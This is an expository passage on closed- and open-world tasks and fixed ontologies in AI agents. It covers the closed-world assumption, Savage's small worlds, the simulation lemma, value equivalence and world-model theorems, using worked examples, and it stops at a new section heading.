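# Closed-World and Open-World Tasks: Where a Fixed Ontology Is Enough

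## What it means to fix an ontology, and what makes a task closed or open

Only some tasks can be described completely in advance. A chess program never needs a new kind of piece, because the rulebook fixes the six kinds, the 64 squares and the legal moves before the first game. A program that reads chest X-rays has no such rulebook. In *CheXpert*, Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019) released 224,316 chest radiographs from Stanford Hospital for training such programs, with labels for 14 observations, including pneumonia, fracture and "No Finding". A classifier trained on those labels outputs 14 probabilities, but none for COVID-19, because the hospital took the images between 2002 and 2017, before the disease appeared.

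Whoever builds or directs an agent (a program, person or firm that chooses actions toward a goal) has to decide how much of its model of the world may change while it works. A fixed model is easier to inspect and easier to write goals in. The question is how much performance an agent loses when it is not allowed to revise its model, and how sharply that loss depends on the kind of task.

### States, ontologies and world models

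The word "state" comes from decision theory. In *Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, Savage (1972) defines the world as whatever object a person is concerned about, and a state as a description of it "leaving no relevant aspect undescribed". The object can be as small as one egg. If the only question is whether that egg is rotten, the world has two states. If the question is which of a dozen eggs are rotten, it has 2^12, or 4,096.

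An ontology is the set of variables and kinds of thing that a model can represent, as distinct from beliefs about their values. A cook who wonders whether an egg is rotten is missing only the value of a variable. If the cook has never heard of salmonella, the variable itself is missing, and smelling the egg won't add it. A world model is what an agent uses to predict the results of its actions, and it consists of an ontology plus the rules or probabilities that link the ontology's variables.

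A task is closed if someone can list its relevant states, actions, rules and measure of success in advance, and the list stays correct. It is open if something outside the list can change which action is best. Unlisted events alone don't make a task open. If a spectator faints during a chess match, no move becomes better or worse. AI researchers use these terms more loosely, and Xu's *What Do You Mean by "Open World"?* sorts the meanings in use into partially and fully open worlds.

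### Three grades of freezing

Suppose a thermostat plans ahead to reach 20°C at its sensor by seven in the morning. Its world model has variables for the sensor temperature, the outdoor temperature and whether the heater is on. Two numbers link them: the heater adds 3 degrees an hour, and each hour the house loses a tenth of the difference between indoors and outdoors. If it is 0°C outside and 15°C inside that night, the model predicts about four hours of heating, so the thermostat turns the heater on at three.

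Under a full freeze, neither the variables nor the numbers may change, though the thermostat still tracks the current temperature. Suppose the owner insulates the loft and halves the heat loss. The heater still comes on at three, the house reaches 20°C at about twenty past five, and the owner pays for more than an hour and a half of unneeded warmth. Nothing worse happens because the thermostat has feedback, which means it measures the result of an action and uses the measurement to correct the next one, in this case by switching the heater off.

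With fixed variables, the thermostat may refit the numbers to new data but can't change the list of variables. After some nights of readings, its estimate of the loss rate falls from a tenth to a twentieth, and the heater comes on at about twenty to five. Then a guest starts leaving a window open on some nights. The ontology has no variable for the window, so the thermostat can only account for the extra heat loss by raising its estimate of the house's loss rate. The estimate settles at a value that is too high for nights when the window is shut and too low for nights when it is open.

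When only the goal variables are fixed, a system can add other variables to its model but can't change the ones that define its goal. The thermostat can add variables for the window, sunlight, or the number of people at home, but its goal remains 20°C at the sensor. If the sensor is in the hall and the owner cares about the bedroom, the heater will stay off when the hall is warm enough, even if the richer model accurately predicts that the bedroom will be cold.

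The main reason to fix an ontology is that a goal written in its variables keeps its meaning for as long as those variables exist. If an agent replaces its ontology, its goal may be undefined in the new one, and the agent cannot plan until something determines what the goal now refers to. De Blanc (2011) called this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the case in which objects that people value turn out not to be part of a better model of the world. Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) addresses the same problem for the designer, and proposes defining goals over objects in a model that the agent learns. If nothing in the learned model matches the designer's specification, the agent fails or keeps searching for something that does. A fixed ontology avoids the problem, though de Blanc says that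 an agent with one is "not a very powerful agent".

### Frozen weights are not a frozen ontology

A language model's weights, the numbers set during training, do not change in ordinary use. The model's concepts are still not completely fixed, because the text in its context, meaning everything it reads before it answers, can supply concepts that training did not.

In *KoAGE*, Kim, Jeon and Lee (2026) tested 21 models on Korean neologisms and reported separate scores for words that appeared after each model's training data ended. Given only the word, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol correctly defined 19.5 percent of these later words and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 defined 11.2 percent. Given one sentence that used the word, they reached 41.5 and 41.8 percent, with no change to their weights. This is good evidence that frozen models can take in new vocabulary, but weaker evidence that they can take in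 new variables, because a new word often names something familiar. For example, one item is a clipped compound for a sudden awkward silence, which any speaker could already have described.

In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations* (2025), Park and colleagues placed common words such as "apple" and "bird" at arbitrary positions on a grid and gave a model sequences of words produced by moving at random between neighbouring squares. The model's internal representations of the words came to mirror the grid, whose layout was unrelated to the words' ordinary meanings.

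However, a model that represents a structure may still struggle to use it. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) reproduced the grid result in four open-weights models, then tested whether the models could use the grid. After the walk, the models saw examples of a rule, such as "go two squares down", and had to apply it to a new word. On a 4-by-4 grid they scored about 40 percent. When the researchers wrote out the coordinates of every word in plain text, some models scored above 75 percent, so difficulty with the rule itself cannot explain the whole failure. The leading reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering, succeeded on such tasks only some of the time.

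Calling a language model "frozen" is misleading because its effective weights change with its context even when its stored weights don't. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically that running a transformer block (the repeating unit of these networks) on a prompt with context is equivalent to running it without the context but with slightly altered weights. Fully freezing a language model would therefore also require restricting its context to readings of variables it already had.

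### Capability cost

Write P_free(T) for the performance on task T of an agent that may revise its world model, and P_fixed(T) for the performance of an otherwise identical agent that may not. The capability cost of the restriction is

C(T) = P_free(T) − P_fixed(T).

The effect of freezing on performance depends on the grade of freezing and the task. Freezing can have no effect, or even help, since an agent that is free to revise may respond to a false alarm and spoil a model that was right. The effect also depends on the horizon, the number of future steps that matter to how well the agent does. A wrong loss rate hardly matters when a thermostat is controlling the next minute, but it matters a good deal when the thermostat is planning at 3 a.m. for 7 a.m.

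Hardly anyone measures this difference directly, because the definition asks for twins. The nearest thing to a systematic attempt is SAIL-ON, a programme that the US defence research agency DARPA ran from 2019 to 2023. Its evaluators changed the rules of games and other test environments without warning and watched how agents coped. Holder, Langley and colleagues (2025), in *Introduction to open-world AI*, give the programme's measures, one of which is the adaptive agent's share of total performance after the change:

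PTI = P_adaptive / (P_adaptive + P_baseline).

The baseline was a state-of-the-art agent with no way to handle such changes, and it generally had a different design from the adaptive agent. Suppose the adaptive agent wins 60 percent of its games after the change and the baseline wins 40 percent. The score is 0.6, but it does not separate the effect of revising the model from that of playing better to begin with. Some agents in the programme did not adapt at all but still kept performing well, because their method never relied on the detail that changed.

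A proper twin is hard to build. In a neural network, the same weights usually carry both the world model and the skill of acting on it, so revision can't be turned off without affecting the rest. A company or laboratory has no such twin. Most evidence on the loss of capability is therefore indirect, and its value depends on how similar the compared agents are in other respects.

### What is not listed is false

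Database theory gave the phrase "closed world" its exact meaning. Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, uses an airline's records as an example. The records list every flight and the cities it connects. If no entry shows Air Canada flight 103 connecting Vancouver with Toulouse, a clerk concludes that it does not. The clerk is making the closed-world assumption, which is that a positive fact is false if it cannot be proved from the database. Under the open-world assumption, the missing entry means only that the answer is unknown.

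The assumption saves a great deal of writing, since the flights that do not exist far outnumber those that do. But it requires that there be, in Reiter's words, "no gaps in our knowledge". It can also produce a contradiction. Suppose the only entry about the Toulouse flight is that it leaves from Vancouver or from Toronto. Neither departure can be proved on its own, so under the assumption both are false, which contradicts the entry. Reiter proved that this cannot happen in a consistent database of Horn clauses. Each Horn clause asserts at most one positive fact, so such a database cannot contain either-or entries like this one.

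A few years later Reiter (1981), in *Towards a Logical Reconstruction of Database Theory*, distinguished the closed-world assumption from domain closure, which holds that the individuals in the database are the only ones that exist. In the timetable, the closed-world assumption means that there are no unlisted flights between listed cities, while domain closure means that there are no other cities. A fixed ontology also closes the vocabulary. A timetable with columns only for flight, origin, destination and hour cannot record a cloud of volcanic ash. Nor can we infer from a missing entry that there is no cloud, because the timetable has no place for such an entry.

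### Small worlds and large ones

Savage reached the same boundary through the theory of choice. Taken to its limit, his theory requires a person to consider every possible state of the world and choose a single policy for the rest of their life, a demand he called "utterly ridiculous". He contrasted the proverb "look before you leap", which expresses the principle of his theory, with the advice to cross a bridge when you come to it. He thought that in practice people isolate a world small enough to consider in full and apply the theory there. He could give no criteria for choosing that small world, and he suspected that the choice is a matter of judgement and experience.

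In *Making decisions in large worlds*, the economist Ken Binmore uses the proverbs to define small and large worlds. A world is small if you can always look before you leap, and large if there are bridges you cannot cross until you come to them. Bayes' rule, the standard method for learning from evidence, shifts probability among states that are already on a list. In a large world, something can happen that no state on the list describes, and then the rule cannot be applied.

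Chess has a great many states, but it is a small world in the sense that matters for ontologies, because all its possible states can be specified in advance. The rules generate every position that can arise and every move out of it. Savage names chess, along with planning a picnic, as a task no one can handle by looking before leaping, and he was right about the calculation, since no player can survey every line of play. But players lose because they run out of time or skill, never because they meet an event the rules cannot describe, so they can search better without adding new variables.

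Savage also worked out when a small world gives the same advice as the large one around it. A smaller world comes from a larger by neglecting distinctions, and each of its states stands for a whole set of larger ones: "the brown egg is rotten" covers 2,048 states of the dozen. The danger lies in what those sets hide. His example is a man named Jones, who holds lottery tickets that may win him a convertible. In the small world a convertible is a prize with one fixed value. In the large world it is worth more if Jones gets his long holiday somewhere warm. Call the better prize h, the lesser prize g and some event B. If P is the probability of B in the large world, then the probability that someone would infer from Jones's small-world choices is

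Q(B) = P(B) × E(h − g | B) / E(h − g),

where E(h − g) is the average extra value of the better prize and E(h − g | B) is the average when B happens.

Suppose the holiday, B, has a probability of one half, and the convertible is worth 3 units more than nothing if the holiday happens and 1 unit more if it does not. The average is 2, and Q(B) is 0.75. Jones therefore chooses among tickets as if the holiday were 75 percent likely, when its probability is 50 percent. His choices are consistent with one another, so no check inside the small world would catch the error. The two probabilities match for every event only when the neglected distinctions do not affect what the prizes are worth. Savage called a small world that satisfies his consistency axioms a pseudo-microcosm, and kept the name microcosm for one whose probabilities and values also agree with those of the large world.

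### Four nested sets

In the talk *AI in Open Worlds*, Dietterich (2024) describes four nested regions. The innermost is the task, the space of problems the system has to deal with. The next is the modelled universe, which is everything the system's ontology can represent. The third is the known universe, which is what the designer knows about, and the outermost is the possible universe, which is presumably unbounded.

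In a narrow AI system the two inner regions coincide. Dietterich's own case is a program that judges the health of streams from the insects living in them. Entomologists collected 100 specimens from each of 54 groups, and the classifier they trained was right about 90 percent of the time. The United States alone has some 1,200 species of freshwater insects, and a net also brings up leaves and trash. The designers knew all that; the program had no way to represent it. (The problem of noticing that an input belongs to none of the listed classes goes by the name of open-set recognition.)

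Novelty comes in from the outer regions. It is a change in the environment that breaks an assumption built into an agent's model or strategy. Dietterich's examples include COVID-19 in chest X-rays, the Onewheel (a motorized board with a single wheel) for an automated car, and a flat tire. The flat tire adds no new kind of object, but it changes how the car responds to the steering.

In Dietterich's view, foundation models, which are large networks trained on very broad collections of data, expand the modelled universe until it is nearly identical to the known one. He warns, however, that what they have learned may be unreliable. A Onewheel may still be new to such a model, but the model should have the right features to represent it and tell it apart from familiar objects. This removes a large class of failures in which somebody knew about a thing but nobody put it on the list. Foundation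 models still can't cover things that nobody knew about when they were trained. A model trained in 2018 would not have included COVID-19, though it might have been able to use a description of the disease in its context once doctors had written one.

### Three questions to ask of a task

In the X-ray example, whether the old list of diseases is enough depends on the question. During the outbreak in Daegu, South Korea, in early 2020, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Deep-learning algorithms for the interpretation of chest radiographs*, ran a commercial program on images from 279 patients with confirmed COVID-19. The program had been developed to detect major chest diseases such as lung cancer, tuberculosis, pneumonia and collapsed lung. It flagged pneumonia in 95.6 percent of the patients who had it and correctly passed 88.7 percent of those who did not. The old list was good enough for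 deciding whether a patient had pneumonia, but not whether the patient had COVID-19, because a program that can only answer "pneumonia" gives the same answer for the new virus and the old ones. Jang and colleagues state that they tested only the detection of pneumonia.

So whether a task is open depends on both the task and the model. The same program faced a nearly closed task and an open one in the same set of pictures. Chess, usually a closed task, can also become open. Holder and colleagues describe variants in which captured pieces return after a delay, or every piece slides forward one square every three turns. Either variant would be an open task for a program built on the standard rules. They also report that nobody has found a way to tell in advance how hard a task will be, partly because the difficulty depends heavily on the agent.

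Calling a task "open" is too vague, so it is better to ask three separate questions. The first is whether the variables are complete, as they are in chess but not in the X-ray labels, which omit COVID-19. When variables are missing, refitting the model's parameters will not supply them, and Dietterich notes that the repair may require new state variables and new sensors.

The rules of a task can change even when its variables stay the same. The insulated loft and the flat tire both change how the existing variables are linked. An agent with fixed variables can in principle learn the new links by refitting, if it has enough data and enough time before the mistake does serious harm. An agent under a full freeze can't refit, so it has to rely on feedback.

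Whether a task is closed also depends on whether the measure of success is fixed. *Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026), a conceptual paper with no experiments, treats a task as closed to the extent that the conditions for a valid action are settled before work begins. Its example is a request to rebook a trip because a supplier has moved the meeting. Searching for flights is routine, but the request does not give the latest acceptable arrival, the fare increase the company will accept, or the person who must approve an international ticket, and a faster search will not find them. Even an agent with complete variables and stable rules can therefore return an excellent itinerary that it had no authority to book.

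## Theorems on wrong predictions: how the loss grows with horizon and range of goals

A model can have every variable it needs but the wrong numbers, like the thermostat that kept planning with the old heat loss after its owner insulated the loft. Mathematicians can treat this case exactly because the right and wrong models describe the same states and differ only in how likely each state is to follow another. Some theorems limit how much a model error of a given size can reduce performance, while others show how accurate a model must have been if it led to good performance.

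### The simulation lemma

These theorems are about Markov decision processes. Such a process describes a task by its states, its actions, the probability that an action in one state leads to another state, and the reward for each step. The probabilities depend only on the current state and action, and the rewards here lie between 0 and 1. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state.

With a discount factor γ, a reward t steps ahead counts γ^t times as much as a reward now, so at γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps ahead counts about 35 percent as much. We can also read γ as the chance that the task continues after each step. The task then lasts 1/(1−γ) steps on average, which is 10 steps at γ = 0.9, 100 at 0.99 and 1,000 at 0.999. Since the reward at each step is at most 1, the agent's expected total reward is at most 1/(1−γ) too.

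Kearns and Singh introduced the simulation lemma in 2002. It limits the gap between what a policy earns in the real environment and what a model predicts it will earn. The model can err by up to ε_R in its rewards and by up to ε_T in its probabilities, where ε_T adds up the errors over all possible next states. If a model puts 1 percent too much probability on one next state and 1 percent too little on another, ε_T is 0.02. The gap is then at most

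ε_R/(1−γ) + γε_T / (2(1−γ)²).

The squared term makes this grow very fast with the horizon, and too fast to be useful. The usual proof adds a fresh 1 percent of misplaced probability at every step, and over a long task that comes to more than 100 percent. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, corrected the count and proved that the gap is at most

1/(1−γ) − (1−ε_R) / (1−γ(1−ε_T/2)).

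The proof is based on the overlap between the predicted future and the true one, which is the probability they place on the same states. The overlap is complete at the start, and at least a fraction 1 − ε_T/2 of it survives each step, so at least (1 − ε_T/2)^t is left after t steps. With ε_T = 0.02, this lower bound is 90 percent after 10 steps, 37 percent after 100 and almost zero after 1,000. Within the overlap, the model's rewards are off by at most ε_R. Outside it, at worst, the reward is 1 at every step in one future and 0 in the other. Adding up these differences, with later steps discounted, gives the formula.

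For a model with perfect rewards (ε_R = 0) and ε_T = 0.02, the limits are these shares of the most an agent can earn:

| γ | Average length of task | Original lemma | Lobel and Parr | Twice Lobel and Parr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 9% | 8% | 17% |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 99% | 50% | 99.5% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 999% | 91% | over 100% |

The same 1 percent error that does little harm over ten steps can ruin the prediction over a thousand. This happens even without discounting. Lobel and Parr also give limits for tasks with a fixed number of equally weighted steps: 4 percent for 10 steps, 37 percent for 100 and 90 percent for 1,000.

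The discounted formula is the tightest possible bound without further assumptions, because Lobel and Parr found a case that reaches it. In their example, the process stays in one state forever and receives a reward of 1 at every step. The model wrongly includes a 1 percent chance, at each step, of moving to a second state where the reward is 0 forever. At γ = 0.99, the first state's true value is 100, but its value under the model is about 50.

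### From a wrong forecast to a wrong choice

A wrong forecast does harm only when it leads the agent to pick a worse policy, and the last column of the table limits the resulting loss. Suppose the model's forecasts can be off by up to 8 points. The best policy is worth 60 but the model predicts 52, and another is worth 45 but the model predicts 53. The agent picks the second policy and loses 15 points. It cannot lose more than 16, because the model can underestimate the best policy and overestimate the chosen one by at most 8 points each.

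The doubled figure is therefore a ceiling on the capability lost to a full freeze, if the agent plans perfectly with its frozen model and its twin has learned the right numbers. This ceiling covers the worst possible environment, and the loss is smaller in most environments. At γ = 0.999 the ceiling is uninformative because it is no lower than the maximum possible loss.

Typical losses are smaller partly because agents don't visit every state. The formula uses the model's largest error anywhere, whereas *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, 2024) states the lemma with the error averaged over the states a policy reaches. If a robot's route never enters the basement, errors in its map of the basement don't affect how well it carries out that route.

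Engineers nonetheless report that errors in learned models accumulate faster than the theory predicts. Jiang suggests that they are measuring a different error. Many learned models output a single next state, such as a video frame, and are trained to make it close to the real one. But a frame with a few wrong pixels can show a position that the game never produces, so its overlap with the truth is zero. A close prediction is good enough when similar states have similar values. Predicting 19.9°C instead of 20°C is strictly wrong, but it hardly affects a heating plan. Jiang gives linear control, in which effects are proportional to causes, as a case where such models work both in theory and in practice.

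### Wrong models that cost nothing

Some badly wrong models cause no loss in planning. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) worked out when this happens in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Planning programs usually score a state by adding the reward for the next step to the discounted average score of the states that may follow. Two models are value equivalent, for a given set of policies and scores, if this calculation gives the same results in both. A planner that uses only those policies and scores will therefore make the same plans with either model.

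Suppose a robot carries parcels through an office lobby where a screen alternates between news and weather at every step. The robot's model includes the screen's content in every state but predicts that it never changes. The model therefore gets every next state wrong, and ε_T takes its largest possible value, 2. At γ = 0.99, Lobel and Parr's formula allows for an error of 99 percent of the maximum. The actual loss is zero, because the screen doesn't affect when any parcel arrives.

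In *Proper Value Equivalence*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021) proved that a model can give a variable like the screen any behaviour without affecting the values of policies. They also proved that if a model gives the right value for every policy, the best policy in the model is the best in reality. The values must be right even for policies the agent will reject, because if the model misjudges just one policy, and that policy is the only best one, the agent may never choose it.

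*Dual-Frontier* (2026) gives a small example in which a wrong prediction loses the agent all the available reward. The agent chooses once between two actions, each of which leads to either a good state with a reward or a bad state without one. Its model predicts that both lead to the bad state, so it rates them equally and takes the first, which does lead there. The second would have led to the good state, but the agent's experience always matches its prediction, so it never sees evidence against its model. Freezing the model therefore makes the agent no less capable than an otherwise identical one that can revise its model, unless that other agent also experiments.

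The example also has a third action, which always reaches the good state but which the agent never considers. If the second action would in fact have failed, correcting the model would not help the agent, and the fault lies in the short list of actions it compares. The agent's record looks the same whether or not the second action would have failed, and *Dual-Frontier* proves that no amount of such data can distinguish the two cases. The logs of a deployed agent therefore cannot always show how much of its failure comes from its model.

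Harmless errors also become harmful when the goals change. If someone asks the parcel robot to bring a visitor to the screen when the weather is on, its model fails at once. Grimm and colleagues calculate how the choice of models narrows as a model has to give correct results in more cases. In a task with 10 states and 2 actions, 180 numbers describe how states follow one another. If a model has to give correct results for two suitably different policies and five independent ways of scoring states, at most 100 of those numbers remain free. With ten independent ways of scoring, none do, so only the true model is left.

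Even when a harmless wrong model exists, training may not find it. Grimm and colleagues suggest that value equivalence explains the success of programs such as MuZero, a game-playing system that learns to predict rewards and values rather than full board positions. Jiang shows that training a model only to predict rewards can fail when outcomes are random. In his example, the first step leads at random to state A, where going left gives a reward of 1 and going right gives 0, or to state C, where the rewards are reversed. A false model predicts that the first step leads to state B, where both directions give 1/2. When left and right are chosen at random, the mean squared error in predicted rewards is 1/4 for the false model and 1/2 for the true one, so training selects the false model. But an agent that observes which state it has reached can get a reward of 1 every time, while the false model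 predicts only 1/2 for that policy.

A model can also go wrong by predicting too much. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies AI agents that write machine-learning programs and must decide which ones are worth running. In its hypothetical example, one program succeeds 80 percent of the time and another 30 percent. Each run also produces ten irrelevant yes-or-no log entries, which read "yes" 10 percent of the time for the better program and 90 percent for the worse. If a model must fit a single probability per program to the whole log, it gives about 0.16 for the better program and 0.85 for the worse, so ranking the programs by this number always favors the worse one.

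Lee and colleagues then trained a model to pick the better program directly, without predicting the run. It was right on 79.4 percent of 12,438 new pairs, while general-purpose language models that compared the programs were right on 53 to 62 percent. The comparison favors the trained model, because it had trained on 5,000 pairs from the same 26 tasks and the language models had not. On pairs where both programs were new to it, it scored 71.5 percent. It is still a good example of a narrow goal that needs only a narrow model, though it would not help someone who wanted to know how long a program takes to run.

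### What general competence requires

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that an agent that can reach a wide enough range of long goals must have learned how its environment works, whatever its design. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that an agent can act intelligently by reacting to what it senses. Many later systems learned to act without an explicit model, but the theorem implies that they could not become generally competent without learning how their environment works.

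The goals in these theorems are sequences of subgoals, and a goal's depth, n, is the number of subgoals it contains. A goal may also offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might either carry out every step of a repair or find an engineer and report the fault. The agent's failure rate, δ, measures how far it falls short of the best possible agent. If δ = 0.1, the agent achieves every goal at least 90 percent as often as the best agent would.

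Now take any probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state. Theorem 1 shows that anyone who can ask the agent to pursue different goals, and watch what it does, can work out an estimate P̂ with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1−P) / ((n−1)(1−δ)) ).

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a robot's gripper holds a slippery part with probability P. To succeed, the robot must either press a red button and then have the grip hold at most k times in 25 attempts, or press a blue button and then have it hold more than k times. A competent robot presses blue when k is small and red when k is large. The value of k at which it switches gives an estimate of P, even if no part of its program stores P as a number.

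If P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the limit on the error is about 0.75 at depth 2. This limit is uninformative, because an estimate between 0 and 1 cannot miss 0.5 by more than 0.5. At depth 51, which corresponds to the 25 attempts, the limit is about 0.11. The actual error is only 0.02, because a robot with δ = 0.1 has to switch at 12 or 13, which gives an estimate of 0.48 or 0.52.

Depth matters more than reliability. An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best one (δ = 0.9) still reveals P to within about 0.1 if it maintains that rate on goals of depth 501. However, an agent can miss rare events. If P is 0.01, the error limit at depth 51 is about 0.02, so the agent can treat the event as impossible and still meet the standard.

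Richens and colleagues tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random exploration, then recovered each agent's model from its choices alone. For goals of depth 50, the average error fell from 0.157 with the least training to 0.034 with the most. The method worked even though every agent failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. But these agents already planned with explicit models, so the experiment is evidence only that an outsider can recover a model from an agent's behaviour. The claim that agents built without models acquire them rests on the proof.

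Theorem 2 covers agents that care only about the next state. Even if such an agent acts perfectly, its choices can't be used to bound any of the transition probabilities. To open a door in one step, for example, an agent only needs to know which of two buttons is more likely to work, not whether the chances are 90 and 60 percent or 20 and 10. If both buttons are equally likely to work, it can press either without knowing their chances. Such an agent may still have a good model, but it doesn't need one to act perfectly.

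The simulation lemma shows that a small error can do only limited harm over a short horizon, but it does not show that a large error must do harm. Value equivalence explains why an agent with a very poor model can still achieve a single goal, even a distant one, just as a courier who has memorised one route can follow it without a map. However, Theorem 1 shows that an agent that must handle many long goals will fail at some of them if its model is poor. Both the length of the task and the variety of goals therefore matter to a designer who wants to freeze a model's numbers.

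### Replies and extensions

Several papers have since relaxed the assumptions of Theorem 1. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended it to agents that choose partly at random and to partially observed environments. For agents that randomise, the proof requires a failure rate below one half. Cifuentes also showed that far fewer goals are enough. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) requires an agent to do well on average rather than on every test goal, and its estimates also get more precise as goals get deeper.

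*World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is a more critical reply. It proves that if an agent is less than optimal and chooses by a fixed rule from its goal and the present state alone, then for any failure rate below 100 percent, the agent fails more often than that on some deep enough goal. The proof doesn't cover agents that remember what they have done, and a long sequence of subgoals often requires memory. But it supports the practical complaint that real agents are good at some things and hopeless at others, so a theorem about agents that are good at everything may apply to none of them.

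Lu and colleagues therefore certify a model one transition at a time. They point out that an agent on a shopping website may depend on a single step, such as logging in or submitting the checkout form, and can have a completely wrong model of pages it doesn't need. If the agent does well on goals that isolate one transition, they prove that the error for that transition is at most

(1/(2(n+1))) × 1/(1−2δ) + (δ/(1−2δ)) × P(1−P).

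For P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and n = 51, this is about 0.04, compared with 0.11 from Theorem 1. The weakness is that their certification algorithm needs a reference value for P as input, so it can be used only when someone already knows the correct value.

### The states are given in advance

None of these results measures how much loss a missing variable causes. Lobel and Parr compare two models that share the same states and actions. Richens and colleagues assume a finite set of states with probabilities that never change, and every bet in their method names one of those states, so the method cannot offer a bet about a state outside the set. Cifuentes allows the agent to see the states imperfectly, but the set of states is still fixed. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) adds that earlier theorems of this kind also assume the agent is told which task or environment it is in, whereas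 an agent in a new place has to infer that from experience.

Even with a complete list, an agent in a changing environment needs more knowledge than Theorem 1 guarantees. Suppose a warning light and the pressure in a pipe always rise and fall together. An agent can reach every goal in that plant without knowing which one causes the other. But after an electrician rewires the light, an agent that thinks the light controls the pressure may try to lower the pressure by switching off the light. Richens and Everitt proved in 2024 that agents able to adapt to a wide range of such changes must have learned a causal model. Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with new environments takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in an old one. They expect that when an accurate model can't be learned in advance, an agent with long-range goals will have to keep learning as it works, which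 a full freeze prevents.

An agent with fixed variables can still learn, and if its list of variables is complete, enough varied data will bring its errors towards zero. More data won't do the same for the thermostat, which has no variable for the guest's open window. An engineer who knows about the window could calculate the error, ε_T, and use it in the simulation lemma, but the thermostat can't because the calculation requires the missing variable.

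## Theory and thought experiments on missing variables

When a model's list of states is incomplete, the loss depends on whether reaching the goal requires the missing state. Even a corridor with one more square than the model lists can produce either no loss or total loss.

### A corridor with one square too many

In an example by de Blanc, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares, but the corridor has five. The agent can move left or right, and if it tries to move past an end, it stays where it is. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end, or somewhere in the middle.

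Suppose the agent starts at the left end and wants to stand at the right end, which is the goal in de Blanc's paper. The best policy in both the four-square model and the real corridor is to keep moving right. The agent arrives after four moves instead of the predicted three, but an agent with a perfect map would also need four, so the frozen model does not reduce the agent's capability on this task.

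Suppose the goal is to stand one step from the right end (this reference's addition, not de Blanc's). In the model the target is the third square, so the shortest plan is two moves right. In the real corridor the target is the fourth square, so the agent stops one square short. The agent never discovers the error, because it sees "left end", "middle", "middle", exactly as the model predicts. As in the *Dual-Frontier* example, freedom to revise the model would help only if the agent also experimented, here by walking further.

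The frozen agent would succeed if it walked until it saw the right end and then stepped back. This plan works in a corridor of any length, because the agent relies on what it sees instead of the model's count of squares. But in the model, this plan takes four moves and the two-move plan looks equally certain to succeed, so a planner that minimizes moves will reject it.

If the agent adopts a five-square model, it has to translate its goal. De Blanc's method looks for one map from the new squares to the old ones and another back. Using these maps, the agent should be able to translate its position into the other model, predict the result of a move there, translate the answer back, and get roughly what its own model predicts. The two models should also agree on what the agent will see. A simple search program matched the end squares of the two models, the new second square with the old second,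 and the new fourth with the old third. It split the new middle square about evenly between the old second and third.

Under this map, both the goal of standing at the right end and the added goal keep their meaning. For the added goal, the fourth square gets a value of 1 and the middle square about one half, so the agent correctly goes to the fourth square. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large ontologies. It also requires the two models to have nearly the same structure, as the two corridors do but classical and quantum physics, for example, do not.

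### The price of a hidden condition

The loss in the corridor is all or nothing, but loss can also vary, as when a driver chooses between a shortcut over a bridge and a longer, safe road. The shortcut gives a reward of 1 normally and −9 when the bridge is icy, and the safe road always gives 0.5. The bridge is icy on a fraction p of days, but the driver's model has no variable for ice.

A driver who can see the ice takes the short cut on every other day and earns 1 − 0.5p on average. With fixed variables, the driver can only keep an average for the short cut, which is 1 − 10p, and takes it as long as that average is above 0.5. This means that the driver switches to the safe road when p rises above 0.05. Under a full freeze, a driver whose model dates from a time without ice takes the short cut every day. The losses, compared with the driver who sees the ice, are:

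| Share of days with ice (p) | Earnings if the driver sees ice | Loss with fixed variables | Loss under a full freeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.095 | 0.095 |
| 0.05 | 0.975 | 0.475 | 0.475 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 4.75 |

With fixed variables, the loss is greatest when p is 5 percent. It falls as p rises further, because the safe road is the right choice more often. Under a full freeze, the loss is 9.5p, so it keeps rising. Refitting the average therefore limits the loss only when the hazard is common; below 5 percent, the two restricted drivers behave identically.

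The table also assumes that the driver has finished refitting. Suppose the short cut has yielded 1 on each of a thousand trips, and then ice begins to form on half of all days. If the driver weighs all past trips equally, the average takes about 111 more trips to fall to 0.5. The driver loses 4.75 a trip during that delay, or about 530 in total. After that, the driver stays on the safe road and gets no more data about the bridge. If the ice disappears, the driver will keep losing 0.5 a day without knowing it.

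Economists have a name for the loss with fixed variables: it is the value of the missing signal. The textbook *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) defines this as the best expected payoff with the signal minus the best without it:

V = E[ max_a E(u(a) | s) ] − max_a E[u(a)],

where u(a) is the payoff of action a and s is the signal. A signal has value only if it can change the choice. Adding ice to the driver's ontology is worth nothing here if the driver still can't detect it, because the best choice then still depends only on the average. An imperfect sensor can be worth a lot. At p = 0.05, a sensor that is right 90 percent of the time, with or without ice, raises the driver's earnings from 0.5 to 0.88, which recovers 0.38 of the 0.475 loss.

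The same textbook proves David Blackwell's 1951 theorem that if one signal is a degraded copy of another, the original is at least as valuable in every decision problem. Leaving out a variable degrades a signal in this sense, so an agent with correct probabilities and unlimited time to plan can never gain from it. When smaller models do better in practice, the cause must be limited data, limited computation or mistaken probabilities.

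### When it is safe to merge states

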